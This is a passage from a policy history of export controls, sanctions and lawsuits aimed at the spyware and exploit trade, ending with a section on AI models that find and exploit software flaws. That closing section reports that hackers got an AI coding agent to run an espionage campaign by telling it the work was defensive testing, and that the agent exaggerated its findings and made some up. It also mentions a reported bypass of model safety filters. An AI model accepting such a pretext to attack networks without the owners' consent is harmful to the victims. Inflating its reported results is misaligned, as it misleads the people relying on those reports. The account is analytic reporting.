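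Both definitions depend on who receives the information. The American researcher who reports a flaw to a German manufacturer can now explain how to defeat the product's protections reliably, even if everyone intends to keep the explanation secret. Someone who sells the same explanation to an exploit broker can't use the exemption, because the broker won't fix the flaw. Two academics who compare unpublished exploit techniques may not qualify either, if neither is responsible for a repair.

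Another note excludes software that only installs updates, with the permission of the system's owner or administrator, provided the updated software is not intrusion software or a tool for controlling it. This helps with the hot-patching problem. But the members did not change the definition of intrusion software, although BSA (2017), a software industry group, had urged the new Trump administration to get it revised. Commercial penetration-testing products also stayed on the list, because the disclosure exemption covers technology but not software. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, doubted that the changes did much for legitimate security products used for other purposes.

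### How License Exception ACE works

BIS took almost four more years to put the revised text into US law. It published an interim rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022, and amended it in May 2022. The rule adds the Wassenaar entries to the Commerce Control List, which would normally mean that exporters need a licence for nearly every country. A licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) removes that requirement for most sales.

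An exporter starts with the item. Published software is already outside the regulations, and the 2017 exemptions remove most flaw reports. If a product also has certain encryption functions, the encryption rules usually apply instead. For anything still on the list, the exporter looks at where the customer is and whether the customer is part of a government. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* sets out the current conditions, which produce these results:

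| Customer's country | Government customer | Private customer |
|---|---|---|
| Embargoed (in 2022 Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria) | Not covered | Not covered |
| Groups D:1 and D:5, which include China | Not covered | Covered only in some cases |
| Other group D countries, such as Israel and Taiwan | Not covered, with narrow exceptions | Covered |
| All others | Covered | Covered |

In the second row, ACE covers sales of intrusion tools to banks, insurers, hospitals and the subsidiaries of US companies. It also covers reporting security flaws and responding to attacks. The narrow exceptions in the third row let national incident-response teams receive tools to deal with an attack, and let police receive digital evidence of attacks on the same kinds of organisation.

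Iván Arce gave the example of a US company that wants to send a penetration-testing program to a foreign subsidiary. Suppose the subsidiary is in China and the program falls under the software entry. ACE now covers the export because China is not embargoed, the subsidiary is a favoured private customer, and the company is testing its own devices. Headquarters can send the program the same day without filing anything with BIS.

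If a Chinese telephone company orders the same program to test its own network, and the Chinese state owns 30 per cent of its voting shares, the exporter has to apply for a licence. ACE does not cover the sale because a utility counts as part of a government if the state owns at least 25 per cent of it. A state-owned Chinese bank could receive the program without a licence, because banks keep their favoured status whoever owns them.

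The final condition applies in every country. ACE does not cover a sale if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against an information system "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". Read literally, this means an American spyware maker needs a licence to sell even to a German police force that will use the spyware lawfully, because a police warrant is not the owner's permission.

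Bratus and colleagues wanted to put consent into the definition of controlled software. ACE instead depends on what the seller knew about consent, which investigators can check in contracts and emails.

ACE also solves much of the deemed-export problem. A Chinese engineer at Google's California offices, or a Chinese graduate student at Dartmouth, can usually discuss controlled techniques with colleagues without a licence. Nationals of embargoed countries and people acting for governments in group D still need one.

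Exporters still have to work out which of these conditions they meet. The law firm DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) said the exception depended so heavily on the facts of each sale that it would help with only a narrow subset of exports. In the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), BIS forecast only 170 extra licence applications a year, at about half an hour each, for a total cost of $2,520. Google alone had predicted thousands of applications under the 2015 draft.

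BIS based part of its forecast on the 120 shipments that exporters made in 2020, under existing entries, to countries where private customers would now generally need a licence. It had no such records for the new intrusion entries, so it estimated the other 50 applications from general figures for computer and telecommunications exports. It also counted only the time spent filling in applications, and left out the legal advice that critics such as Robert Graham had complained about.

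### The European Union's approach

The EU's new Dual-Use Regulation came into force in September 2021. Firms need a licence to export listed surveillance products outside the EU. They may also need one for an unlisted product designed for covert surveillance, if the customer may intend to use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The American exception depends mainly on the customer's country and type, but the European rules also require a judgement about how the customer will behave.

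This catch-all lets governments act before Wassenaar members agree on a new entry. It relies heavily on exporters to check their customers and report any danger to the national authorities, though exporters have an obvious reason not to check thoroughly. The European Commission's October 2024 guidelines suggest warning signs, such as a customer's past abuses, and mention facial recognition and location tracking as technologies that might need care. But Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) points out that the guidelines do not oblige firms to search for these signs. Germany's export authority goes a little further and warns firms that "passivity does not protect".

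The definition leaves out some powerful tools. The Swedish company MSAB makes equipment that police use to copy data from locked phones. Sweden's export authority explained that such tools may fall outside the surveillance controls because their makers did not specially design them for covert use. Human Rights Watch calls this a loophole. Trade records show that MSAB exported to India every year from 2023, though Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence of misuse there.

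National governments decide each application. They must take human rights into account, but the regulation does not list countries to which exporters may never sell.

### Licences granted and refused

Member states received 320 applications to export surveillance products in 2024, covering 71 destinations, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Of these, 233 were for systems that intercept telecommunications and 46 were for software that analyses intercepted messages. Only 18 were for intrusion software, although most of the argument since 2013 has been about it.

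| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences granted | 330 | 293 |
| Applications refused | 20 | 13 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions | 5.7% | 4.2% |

For other dual-use goods in 2024, governments reported 487 refusals and 18,549 individual licences, a refusal rate of about 2.6 per cent. The comparison suggests that surveillance products face somewhat closer scrutiny, but it is rough because governments also issue broader licences that cover many sales. Like the NSA's approval rates, the figures leave out sales that firms never proposed. A falling refusal rate could mean that exporters have become more careful or that officials have become more lenient.

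The report also doesn't show the destinations for the 18 intrusion software applications, or whether any of them was among the 13 refusals. The Commission lists applications by product and by destination separately, and gives decisions only as totals for the whole EU. It told Human Rights Watch that so few companies were exporting these products that more detail might reveal their identities. That is a real concern with only 18 applications, but withholding the detail also prevents the public from checking whether the human rights test works.

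Human Rights Watch therefore asked all 27 member states for the data they had sent to the Commission. Seven supplied it, several others reported no applications, and the remaining 12 refused or did not answer. Those 12 included France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters. Two governments asked the Commission how to respond and then copied its suggested refusal almost word for word.

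Even the partial data showed some troubling sales. Bulgaria licensed exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022, after researchers had documented that Azerbaijani authorities were spying on journalists and activists. Poland licensed interception systems for Rwanda in 2023. The Polish ministry replied that several agencies had examined the risk to human rights and found none. Human Rights Watch, which had campaigned for these controls, could not identify the products or show that anyone had misused them. But a finding of no risk is hard to believe given Rwanda's record of spying on dissidents.

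### Three governments act against their own exporters

Italy withdrew Hacking Team's global export licence in spring 2016, about nine months after the leak exposed the company's customers. The licence had allowed the company to sell to many countries without applying separately for each. Afterwards it needed individual permission for sales outside the EU. The company stayed in business and became Memento Labs under new owners in 2019.

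The consequences were more serious for FinFisher, the Munich company behind the spyware that Gamma had once marketed. In 2019 campaigners and journalists filed a criminal complaint accusing it of supplying Turkey without a licence. Investigators searched its premises in 2020, it filed for insolvency in early 2022, and in May 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers with breaking the export licensing rules. The licensing requirement made those charges possible, but outsiders had to start the case. The investigation was probably only one of the company's problems.

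Israel made the largest change. In 2016 it considered stricter rules on intrusion software and then relaxed its policy. In November 2021 the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the defence ministry had cut the list of countries to which firms could export cyber tools from 102 to 37, dropping Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Morocco and Mexico. Earlier that year journalists had revealed widespread abuse of Pegasus, phone spyware from Israel's NSO Group, and weeks before Calcalist's report the United States had put NSO on its Entity List. Foreign pressure is therefore a more likely explanation for the cut than any change in the Wassenaar text.

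A shorter list of permitted destinations does not bind a company's foreign affiliates. Korzak warns that firms can avoid strict licensing by moving their operations to another country. Circles, a surveillance company affiliated with NSO, holds a Bulgarian export licence that runs until 2028. The Bulgarian data do not link Circles to the sales to Azerbaijan, but the company's presence in Bulgaria shows why cutting one country's permitted destinations may not reduce supply by the same amount.

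The Commission began its own evaluation of the EU regulation in 2026 and took comments until 11 September. It is examining whether the rules protect fundamental rights and whether they burden legitimate trade, according to *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. Human Rights Watch wants governments to publish the exporter, customer, value and outcome of each licence application. This would allow licences to be compared with later reports of abuse, but it would not reveal unlicensed sales.

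### Eight years to a working American rule

The security practitioners who opposed the 2015 draft got much of what they wanted. Researchers in every Wassenaar country that adopted the 2017 text can report flaws without a licence to the people who fix them. American companies can test their own foreign offices and let most of their foreign engineers take part. The broad definition of intrusion software remained, but with exemptions and exceptions.

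The American controls took effect eight years and three months after the Wassenaar agreement of December 2013, and nearly seven years after the first US draft. Until then, American companies did not need a licence under the new entries to sell the equipment that runs spyware, although older controls, including those on encryption, still applied to some products.

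## Blacklists, sanctions and prosecutions, 2021 to 2026

Two weeks after publishing its rule on intrusion software in October 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two Israeli firms to the Entity List: NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, and Candiru. It could do this without defining any software. BIS listed them because, according to its *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), both had supplied spyware to foreign governments, which had used it against people such as journalists and activists. BIS also listed Positive Technologies of Russia and COSEINC of Singapore for trafficking in hacking tools.

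Korzak points out that the Wassenaar entries cover a small part of the spyware trade and do not bind countries outside the Arrangement. Blacklisting individual firms avoids both limits and does not need the agreement of 41 other governments.

### What the Entity List stops

The US Entity List restricts what a listed firm can buy from the United States, but not what it can sell. In July 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added four companies from Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware. *Additions to the Entity List* (2023) required a licence for "all items subject to the EAR" and set a presumption that applications would be refused. The requirement covers EAR99 products, so an American company needs a licence to send Intellexa even an ordinary laptop. Three of the four companies were in EU countries, according to BIS's *Commerce Adds Four Entities to Entity List for Trafficking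 in Cyber Exploits* (2023), so the United States was blacklisting firms that European governments were supposed to license.

A listed firm can still download published software, buy foreign equipment with little American content and accept American investment. In early 2025 the American company Integrity Partners invested in Candiru, which had been on the list for more than three years. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls this a "critical enforcement gap". The gap is in the law, because the Entity List controls exports and BIS had no ban on investment to enforce.

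### Frozen money, refused visas and government purchases

Treasury sanctions go much further. Americans generally may not do business with a sanctioned person or firm, and American banks must freeze their assets. Foreign banks often refuse their business too, because those banks need access to dollars.

In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned Intellexa's founder Tal Dilian, his associate Sara Hamou and five companies. Sanctions on individuals suit the spyware trade because its founders tend to start new firms. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, the Atlantic Council's 2024 survey of the market, found that founders of spyware vendors and their suppliers had been involved in 2.2 companies on average. If a sanctioned founder owns at least half of a new company, the sanctions automatically cover it. But the survey identified five other Intellexa companies that the Treasury had not named.

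The Treasury sanctioned five more people and another company that September. In December 2025, it lifted sanctions on three people, including Hamou. An official said the three had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa, but the public notice included no evidence of this. Sanctions are partly meant to persuade people to take such steps.

In February 2024 the State Department introduced visa bans for people involved in the misuse of spyware, including those who develop or sell it, and for their immediate families. By April it had applied the bans to 13 people without publishing their names. The bans may be unpleasant for an executive with children at an American university, but banks and customers can't use them to identify whom to avoid because the names are secret.

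The US government also restricted its own purchases. In March 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14093, which bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware operationally if it poses a significant security risk to the government or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government. Officials consider whether anyone has used the product against Americans, or against activists and journalists abroad. Cancelling contracts with abusive customers counts in a supplier's favor. The order sets a standard for federal purchases and does not cover state or local police.

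An early test of the order involved Paragon, an Israeli firm that presented itself as a more careful supplier than NSO. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary in September 2024, then paused the work within weeks to check that it complied with the order. ICE lifted the pause almost a year later, at the end of August 2025. By then WhatsApp had accused Paragon's customers of targeting about 90 people, including journalists, and Paragon had ended its contracts with Italy. The government did not explain how the product had passed the review.

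### WhatsApp against NSO

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019, after an attacker used a zero-day to send spyware to about 1,400 of its users. It had an advantage over most spyware victims who had gone to court, because its owner, Meta, could pay lawyers for years and had records of the attack on its own servers. NSO argued that it shared foreign governments' legal immunity because it worked for them, but the American courts rejected this.

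SecurityWeek reports that a judge ruled in December 2024 that NSO was liable for the hacking, and that a jury in May 2025 awarded WhatsApp just over $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. The compensation was small because it covered WhatsApp's costs in dealing with the attack, not the harm to the people whose phones NSO's customers had searched.

The punitive award was more than 370 times the compensation. In October 2025, Judge Phyllis Hamilton limited the ratio to nine to one, which reduced the punitive damages to about $4 million. She reasoned that courts had not yet seen enough cases of unlawful smartphone surveillance to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious", according to Scroll.in's *US court bans NSO Group from using spyware to target WhatsApp users*. This reasoning favours early defendants and may be harder to use once courts have seen more cases.

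Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* explains that she based this on the harm to a business that offers privacy as a service. She refused to extend the ban to Facebook and Instagram because Meta had not shown similar harm there. SC Media's *Court cuts NSO Group's damages to Meta by 97%* reports NSO's warning that an injunction "would put NSO's entire enterprise at risk". NSO had reason to exaggerate, and it did survive into 2026. Even so, the ban probably matters more than the damages, because WhatsApp is on a great many phones and a spyware firm that cannot use it loses a convenient way into them.

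### The executive who sold exploits to Russia

Spyware firms depend on people who supply exploits. In 2025 American prosecutors secured the conviction of one of the most senior, Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency. According to Lawfare, he then joined Linchpin Labs, one of two companies that became Trenchant, the exploit-writing division of the defence contractor L3Harris. He later became Trenchant's general manager.

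Between 2022 and 2025 Williams used his access to Trenchant's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components, which the company meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies. He sent them encrypted to a Russian broker under written contracts. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* describes an initial payment for the components, followed by periodic payments for support, much like the instalments Hacking Team paid its suppliers.

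Williams's contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, but he received about $1.3 million, or about $160,000 per component. This was far less than the broker had advertised for complete attacks on phones. He spent the money on watches, jewellery, holidays and property. Williams admitted that Trenchant lost $35 million.

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, each carrying a maximum sentence of ten years. On 24 February 2026 a judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison, followed by three years of supervision. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* records that the judge also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and other valuables.

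Prosecutors did not charge Williams with breaking export law, although a lawyer from the department's export control section worked on the case. For the theft charge, they had to prove that the code was secret, that it had value because it was secret, and that he had stolen it, but not that it matched an entry on a control list. That charge would not work against a researcher who found a flaw independently and sold it to the same broker, because the researcher would have stolen nothing. The government would have to rely on export law or sanctions.

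### Sanctions on Operation Zero

On the day of the sentence, the US government sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero. The Treasury sanctioned its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and the company behind it, Matrix LLC, under an order against malicious cyber activity. The State Department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law against trade secret theft, for the first time, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*. In all, the government sanctioned seven people and companies. They included Zelenyuk's second firm, Special Technology Services, according to SecurityWeek's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*.

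The Treasury found that Operation Zero had resold the stolen code to at least one unauthorised user, according to Cybersecurity Help's *US sanctions Russian cyber broker Operation Zero*. Officials have not said publicly who that user was or which products the code attacked. Unless the makers of those products have patched the flaws, copies of the code can still be used against them despite the prison sentence and the sanctions.

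Operation Zero says it sells only to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government, so losing American customers should hardly hurt it, but losing suppliers might. An American who sells it a flaw now breaks sanctions law, whether or not export rules cover the code. Researchers elsewhere must consider whether a bank or cryptocurrency exchange will handle the payment. The sanctions are less likely to deter someone like Williams, who was already committing a serious crime.

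### The Pall Mall Process

All of these measures were American. Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to get more governments to agree on how states should buy, sell and use commercial hacking tools. Companies, researchers and campaign groups also take part. In April 2025 the process produced a voluntary code of practice for states. About two dozen governments, mostly European, supported it that spring, and the US State Department said the United States would join them.

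The code asks governments to regulate their own use of hacking tools, provide independent oversight, use export licensing to prevent abuse, consider a supplier's record before buying from it, and help victims. It has no inspectors or penalties. Several European governments that took part have been accused of spying on their own journalists or politicians. Taking part could make them easier to criticise, but the code gives victims no new right to sue.

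Israel, India, Russia and China joined neither the founding declaration nor the first group of signatories to the code. Israel and India accounted for 51.7 per cent of the vendors, investors and other participants in the Atlantic Council's 2024 survey. Italy, the third large centre of the trade, did take part in the declaration and the code.

The code covers resellers, distributors and brokers, which many earlier policies ignored. But *Mythical Beasts*, a March 2026 Atlantic Council brief on these intermediaries, finds that the code barely addresses what each of them does. The brief proposes requiring brokers and resellers to disclose their suppliers, investors and parent companies when they bid for government work. It also suggests that Britain and France could certify those with good records, which would then get faster licences for low-risk sales. Participants are now working on a separate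 code for industry, which could include such measures.

### New names and indirect sales

Companies can easily change their names. Candiru has also traded as DF Associates, Grindavik Solutions and Taveta, and is now Saito Tech. Reuters described Appin, an Indian company, as a leading cyberespionage firm. Its parent became Mobile Online Order Management, then Chemieast Engineering, then Sunkissed Organic Farms. In September 2026, according to Techdirt, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to put Appin on the Entity List.

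Not all of this renaming was a response to blacklists. Candiru changed its name every year from 2016 to 2020, before the United States listed it, and the BIS listing also covered its other names. The Atlantic Council found that only seven of the 49 vendors in its sample (14.3 per cent) had changed their names, compared with 34.4 per cent of holding companies, which own the vendors and are harder for outsiders to trace.

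Intermediaries probably weaken the controls more than vendors' name changes do. In 2017 the Israeli vendor Quadream set up a reseller, InReach, to sell its spyware outside Israel and get around EU export rules. Bangladesh, which bans trade with Israel, bought Israeli surveillance equipment through resellers in Hungary and Thailand in 2018. In 2021 it bought from Intellexa through a chain that included a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands. In Mexico, ten resellers handled sales of Pegasus, some under contracts that disguised the product and its maker.

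Most of these cases predate the American blacklists, so they show that the routes were available, not that sanctions created them. They also show why a blacklist needs constant updating, since an official who finds one company in such a chain may not know who supplied it or who the final customer was. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had not updated the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in over a decade, according to Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*.

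### Lost buyers and new investors

NSO is the clearest evidence that blacklisting hurts a vendor. After the 2021 listing, the company struggled with its debts and cut its staff. In 2022 L3Harris, the owner of Trenchant, negotiated to buy NSO's technology but gave up when the White House objected. The listing did not forbid the purchase, but L3Harris depended on government contracts and could see from the listing that its main customer disapproved of NSO.

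Publicity can have a similar effect without any government action. After Google exposed the Israeli vendor Equus Technologies in 2017, the company lost customers and investors and renamed itself MerlinX. Quadream reportedly closed in April 2023, shortly after researchers published an analysis of its spyware. Small vendors with a few government customers seem particularly vulnerable to exposure, though their former employees can take their skills elsewhere.

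However, Graham and colleagues found that the number of American investors in their sample rose from 11 to 31 in 2024. The United States overtook Israel as the country with the most investors in spyware. The private equity firm AE Industrial Partners, for example, invested in Paragon late that year. The blacklists may even have made the remaining vendors more attractive to these investors, by weakening the vendors' competitors and giving investors some idea of which firms Washington would tolerate.

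The figures count investors, not dollars, so they cannot show how much American money entered the trade. The whole sample grew from 435 participants to 561, but only 43 of the 130 additions began in 2024. Others were older firms and people that the researchers had previously missed. The researchers counted a company as active in 2024 unless they found a record of its closure, even if they saw no sign of activity. The data therefore reveal new participants much more reliably than firms that sanctions have quietly put out of business.

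Counts of attacks show no sign that the spyware trade is declining. In 2023 Google's researchers attributed half of the zero-days they found in use to spyware vendors. By 2025 vendors had overtaken state hacking groups for the first time, according to daily.dev's *Intermediaries driving global spyware market expansion*, which summarises a news report. However, investigators can count only the attacks they catch, and government hackers may hide better.

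### NSO, Paragon and Intellexa in late 2026

American investors took control of NSO in October 2025. The company has since published a transparency report, but the Atlantic Council found that it lacked concrete details about customers and supply chains. Because the Entity List had gone so long without updates, the American-owned company was still on it in June 2026.

On 1 December 2026, Polish prosecutors announced charges against nine people over the use of NSO's Pegasus spyware under the previous government. The next day, Prime Minister Donald Tusk claimed that NSO "had full access" to the information that Polish agencies had collected (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). Tusk, who was among the people under surveillance, offered no public proof. NSO has long denied having such access and did not answer questions about the claim.

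Amnesty International told Starks that NSO's own documents show that the company runs the systems that deliver Pegasus and monitors its customers' systems. This claim is weaker than Tusk's, because a firm could do both without reading stolen messages. If true, though, it would make Pegasus partly a service, which a government with power over NSO could interrupt. It would also make it harder for NSO to blame abuse on its customers alone.

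Paragon has stayed off the Entity List and now has an American investor and an American government customer, even though the Italian government used its spyware against human rights defenders.

In February 2026 a Greek court convicted Dilian and three other Intellexa executives of illegally accessing computer systems, breaching the secrecy of communications and violating personal data. They face up to eight years in prison, according to *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026). Thanasis Koukakis, a journalist who was spied on with Predator, had waited almost five years for a ruling. In 2023 the European Parliament called for a fund to pay spyware victims' legal costs and for free technical help to examine their phones. By November 2026 the EU had provided neither.

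## AI models that find and exploit flaws, 2025 to spring 2026

Spyware vendors and penetration-testing firms sold finished tools, which officials could at least examine and name. By 2025, some general-purpose AI models could find a flaw in a program and write an exploit for it on request. In the library example, a single model could find the missing check and write both the script that copies borrowers' records and the patch.

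The model that alarmed officials most in 2026 came from Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco. The company's own announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill in coding and reasoning. The Wassenaar entries on intrusion software fit such a model badly because they cover products specially designed to create, deliver or control that software. Bratus and colleagues worried in 2014 about programs that generate exploits automatically, but researchers built those programs for that one purpose.

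### A threshold of 10²⁶ operations

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to identify the most dangerous models by how much computing went into training them. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the control list. A summary by the law firm Steptoe, *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, describes this as the first export control on model weights. The entry covers closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

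BIS explained how to count these operations. In a simple network, each piece of training data takes about six operations per weight, two to calculate an output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with *N* weights on *D* pieces of data therefore takes about 6*ND* operations. A model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion pieces of text, each typically a short word or part of one.

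Developers also have to count any later training, and sometimes the training of other models. The rule on other models deals with distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If more than a tenth of the operations use unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer must add the operations that generated the data. If that model's weights are unpublished, the developer must also add the operations that trained it. A small model distilled from a large one could therefore need a licence.

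Training computation is measurable, like the parameters BIS favors in its entries for machine tools. Research had linked it to model performance, and developers set a computing budget before they begin training. BIS acknowledged that better measures of capability might emerge.

Under the rule, sending controlled weights anywhere abroad required a licence. An exception covered companies based in the United States and 18 allies, if they stored the weights securely and kept them out of Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS would normally refuse licence applications for exports outside this exception. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) notes that the deemed-export rule would not apply to permanent employees of American and allied companies. A Chinese engineer permanently employed at a Californian laboratory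 could therefore have kept working on the weights.

Published weights were exempt, whatever the model's size. BIS judged that open models' benefits to small firms and independent researchers outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open model, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. The entry thus took into account a form of foreign availability, which Clinton had let officials ignore in 1996 when they controlled encryption.

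The rule put no new limits on hosted access. BIS worried about weights because a thief needs to copy them only once, and anyone who holds them can more easily remove the developer's safeguards. But Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that most foreign customers never receive the weights.

### Two days before the deadline

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and had told officials not to enforce it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The second complaint mainly concerned the rule's limits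 on advanced chips, which affected far more buyers than the entry for model weights.

The withdrawal was incomplete. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, notes that the web version of the announcement used the word "announced" for the rescission, while the PDF used "initiated". Commerce told the auditors that it had only begun the process, so the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026. GAO concluded that Commerce's promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury, another law firm, thought this left companies to decide for themselves how much risk to take.

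The threshold would also have missed some models near the frontier. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, this figure includes later training, so it is comparable with the entry's threshold. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may have used more, so the entry might still have caught the models that worried officials most.

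### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. An agent is a model connected to other software so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Anthropic detected the campaign that September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included technology, finance and chemical companies as well as government bodies (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

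Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data. Its human operators stepped in at only a few points, and had told it that it was doing defensive security testing. Penetration testers and spies ask for much the same work, and the model had no way to check whether the networks' owners had agreed to it.

The hackers got into only a few of their targets, mostly with ordinary open-source tools, and they had to check the model's work because it exaggerated its findings and made some up. Anthropic's own estimate of 80 to 90 per cent measures the model's share of the work, not the quality of that work. Still, a small team was able to attack many organisations at once.

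Entry 4E091 would not have prevented the campaign even if BIS had enforced it, because the hackers used the model as customers and did not need the weights. Hosted access also gave Anthropic a chance to notice the hackers, which no developer would have had if the hackers had run their own copy.

### A simulated attack for £65

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, produced better evidence of what the models could do by testing them on simulated attacks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on computer security, reported the results in March 2026. According to *Frontier AI Accelerates Cyber Attacks*, an online summary of that report, AISI tested seven models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps, or about 14 hours for a human expert. It also used a simulated industrial control system.

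On the company network, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 18 steps without human help. A full attempt cost about £65. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model 18 months earlier.

None of the models finished the attack. They did poorly at reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code) and at managing several processes at once. They also tended to be noisy, so a company monitoring its network would have had a good chance of catching them. The low cost may matter more than the unfinished attack, since a hundred failed attempts would cost an attacker only £6,500.

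The models improved quickly. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart published results from tests on a 32-step simulated corporate network. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, completed all the steps in six or seven of every ten attempts. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reports an AISI finding that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At the faster pace, capabilities would grow eightfold in a year instead of about threefold, although such figures depend heavily on what the testers measure.

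### Anthropic chooses the defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Over the previous few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the widely used video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

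The makers of those two programs had already fixed the flaws. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a hash of the details, as Charlie Miller had done with his exploit.

Anthropic gave the model to chosen defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. The 11 outside launch partners were Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search their own code and open-source programs for flaws, and test their systems by trying to break in. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) shows that Amazon's cloud service began hosting the model the same day.

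Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use of the model. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Partners agreed to tell each other what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic committed to report publicly within 90 days.

Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this restricted release a departure from how companies had previously released closed frontier models. The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction. Woodward and Rogoyski are more suspicious of such announcements in general, because AI companies need enormous investment and warnings about a model's power also advertise it. In this case, the patches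 are evidence that at least some of the flaws were real.

Glasswing was a private export control, like Netragard's rule of selling exploits only to Americans, but much larger. Anthropic decided who counted as a defender, and all the named launch partners were based in the United States. Foreign hospitals and banks would benefit from patches to shared software, but only organisations with access could use the model on programs they had written themselves.

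In October 2026, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three access tiers that security professionals can apply for. Those who qualify can use its most capable models with fewer of the filters that block dangerous requests. Glasswing members moved to a tier called Specialized Access. For everyone else, the filters remain an important safeguard, and a reported way to bypass them led to the June 2026 export order, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

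### OpenAI's trusted users

OpenAI has a similar scheme, which CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* (July 2026) calls Trusted Access in Cyber. The article includes an interview with one member, the network security company Cato Networks, which uses GPT-5.5 and later models to search its own code for flaws, decide which to fix first and test new safeguards. OpenAI restricted its strongest security models, known as Daybreak, to selected organisations.

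Some of OpenAI's safeguards also hindered defenders. Eran Kinsbruner of Checkmarx, a software security firm, complained that he could use the company's tools to scan files on his own computer but not code stored in online repositories, where large companies keep much of theirs. The limit is a rough test of consent, since people are more likely to have permission to examine code already on their machine. But it is easy to download someone else's code, and a company with thousands of repositories may be entitled to scan them remotely.

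### Secret flaws become harder to keep

If many people can search the same software with similar models, they are more likely to find the same flaws. Earlier studies put the yearly chance that outsiders would find a secret flaw at roughly 6 to 13 per cent, depending on the method. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the period since Mythos, but the effect of a higher rate on a stockpile of 100 exploits is easy to calculate:

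| Found by others each year | Still secret after one year | Still secret after five years |
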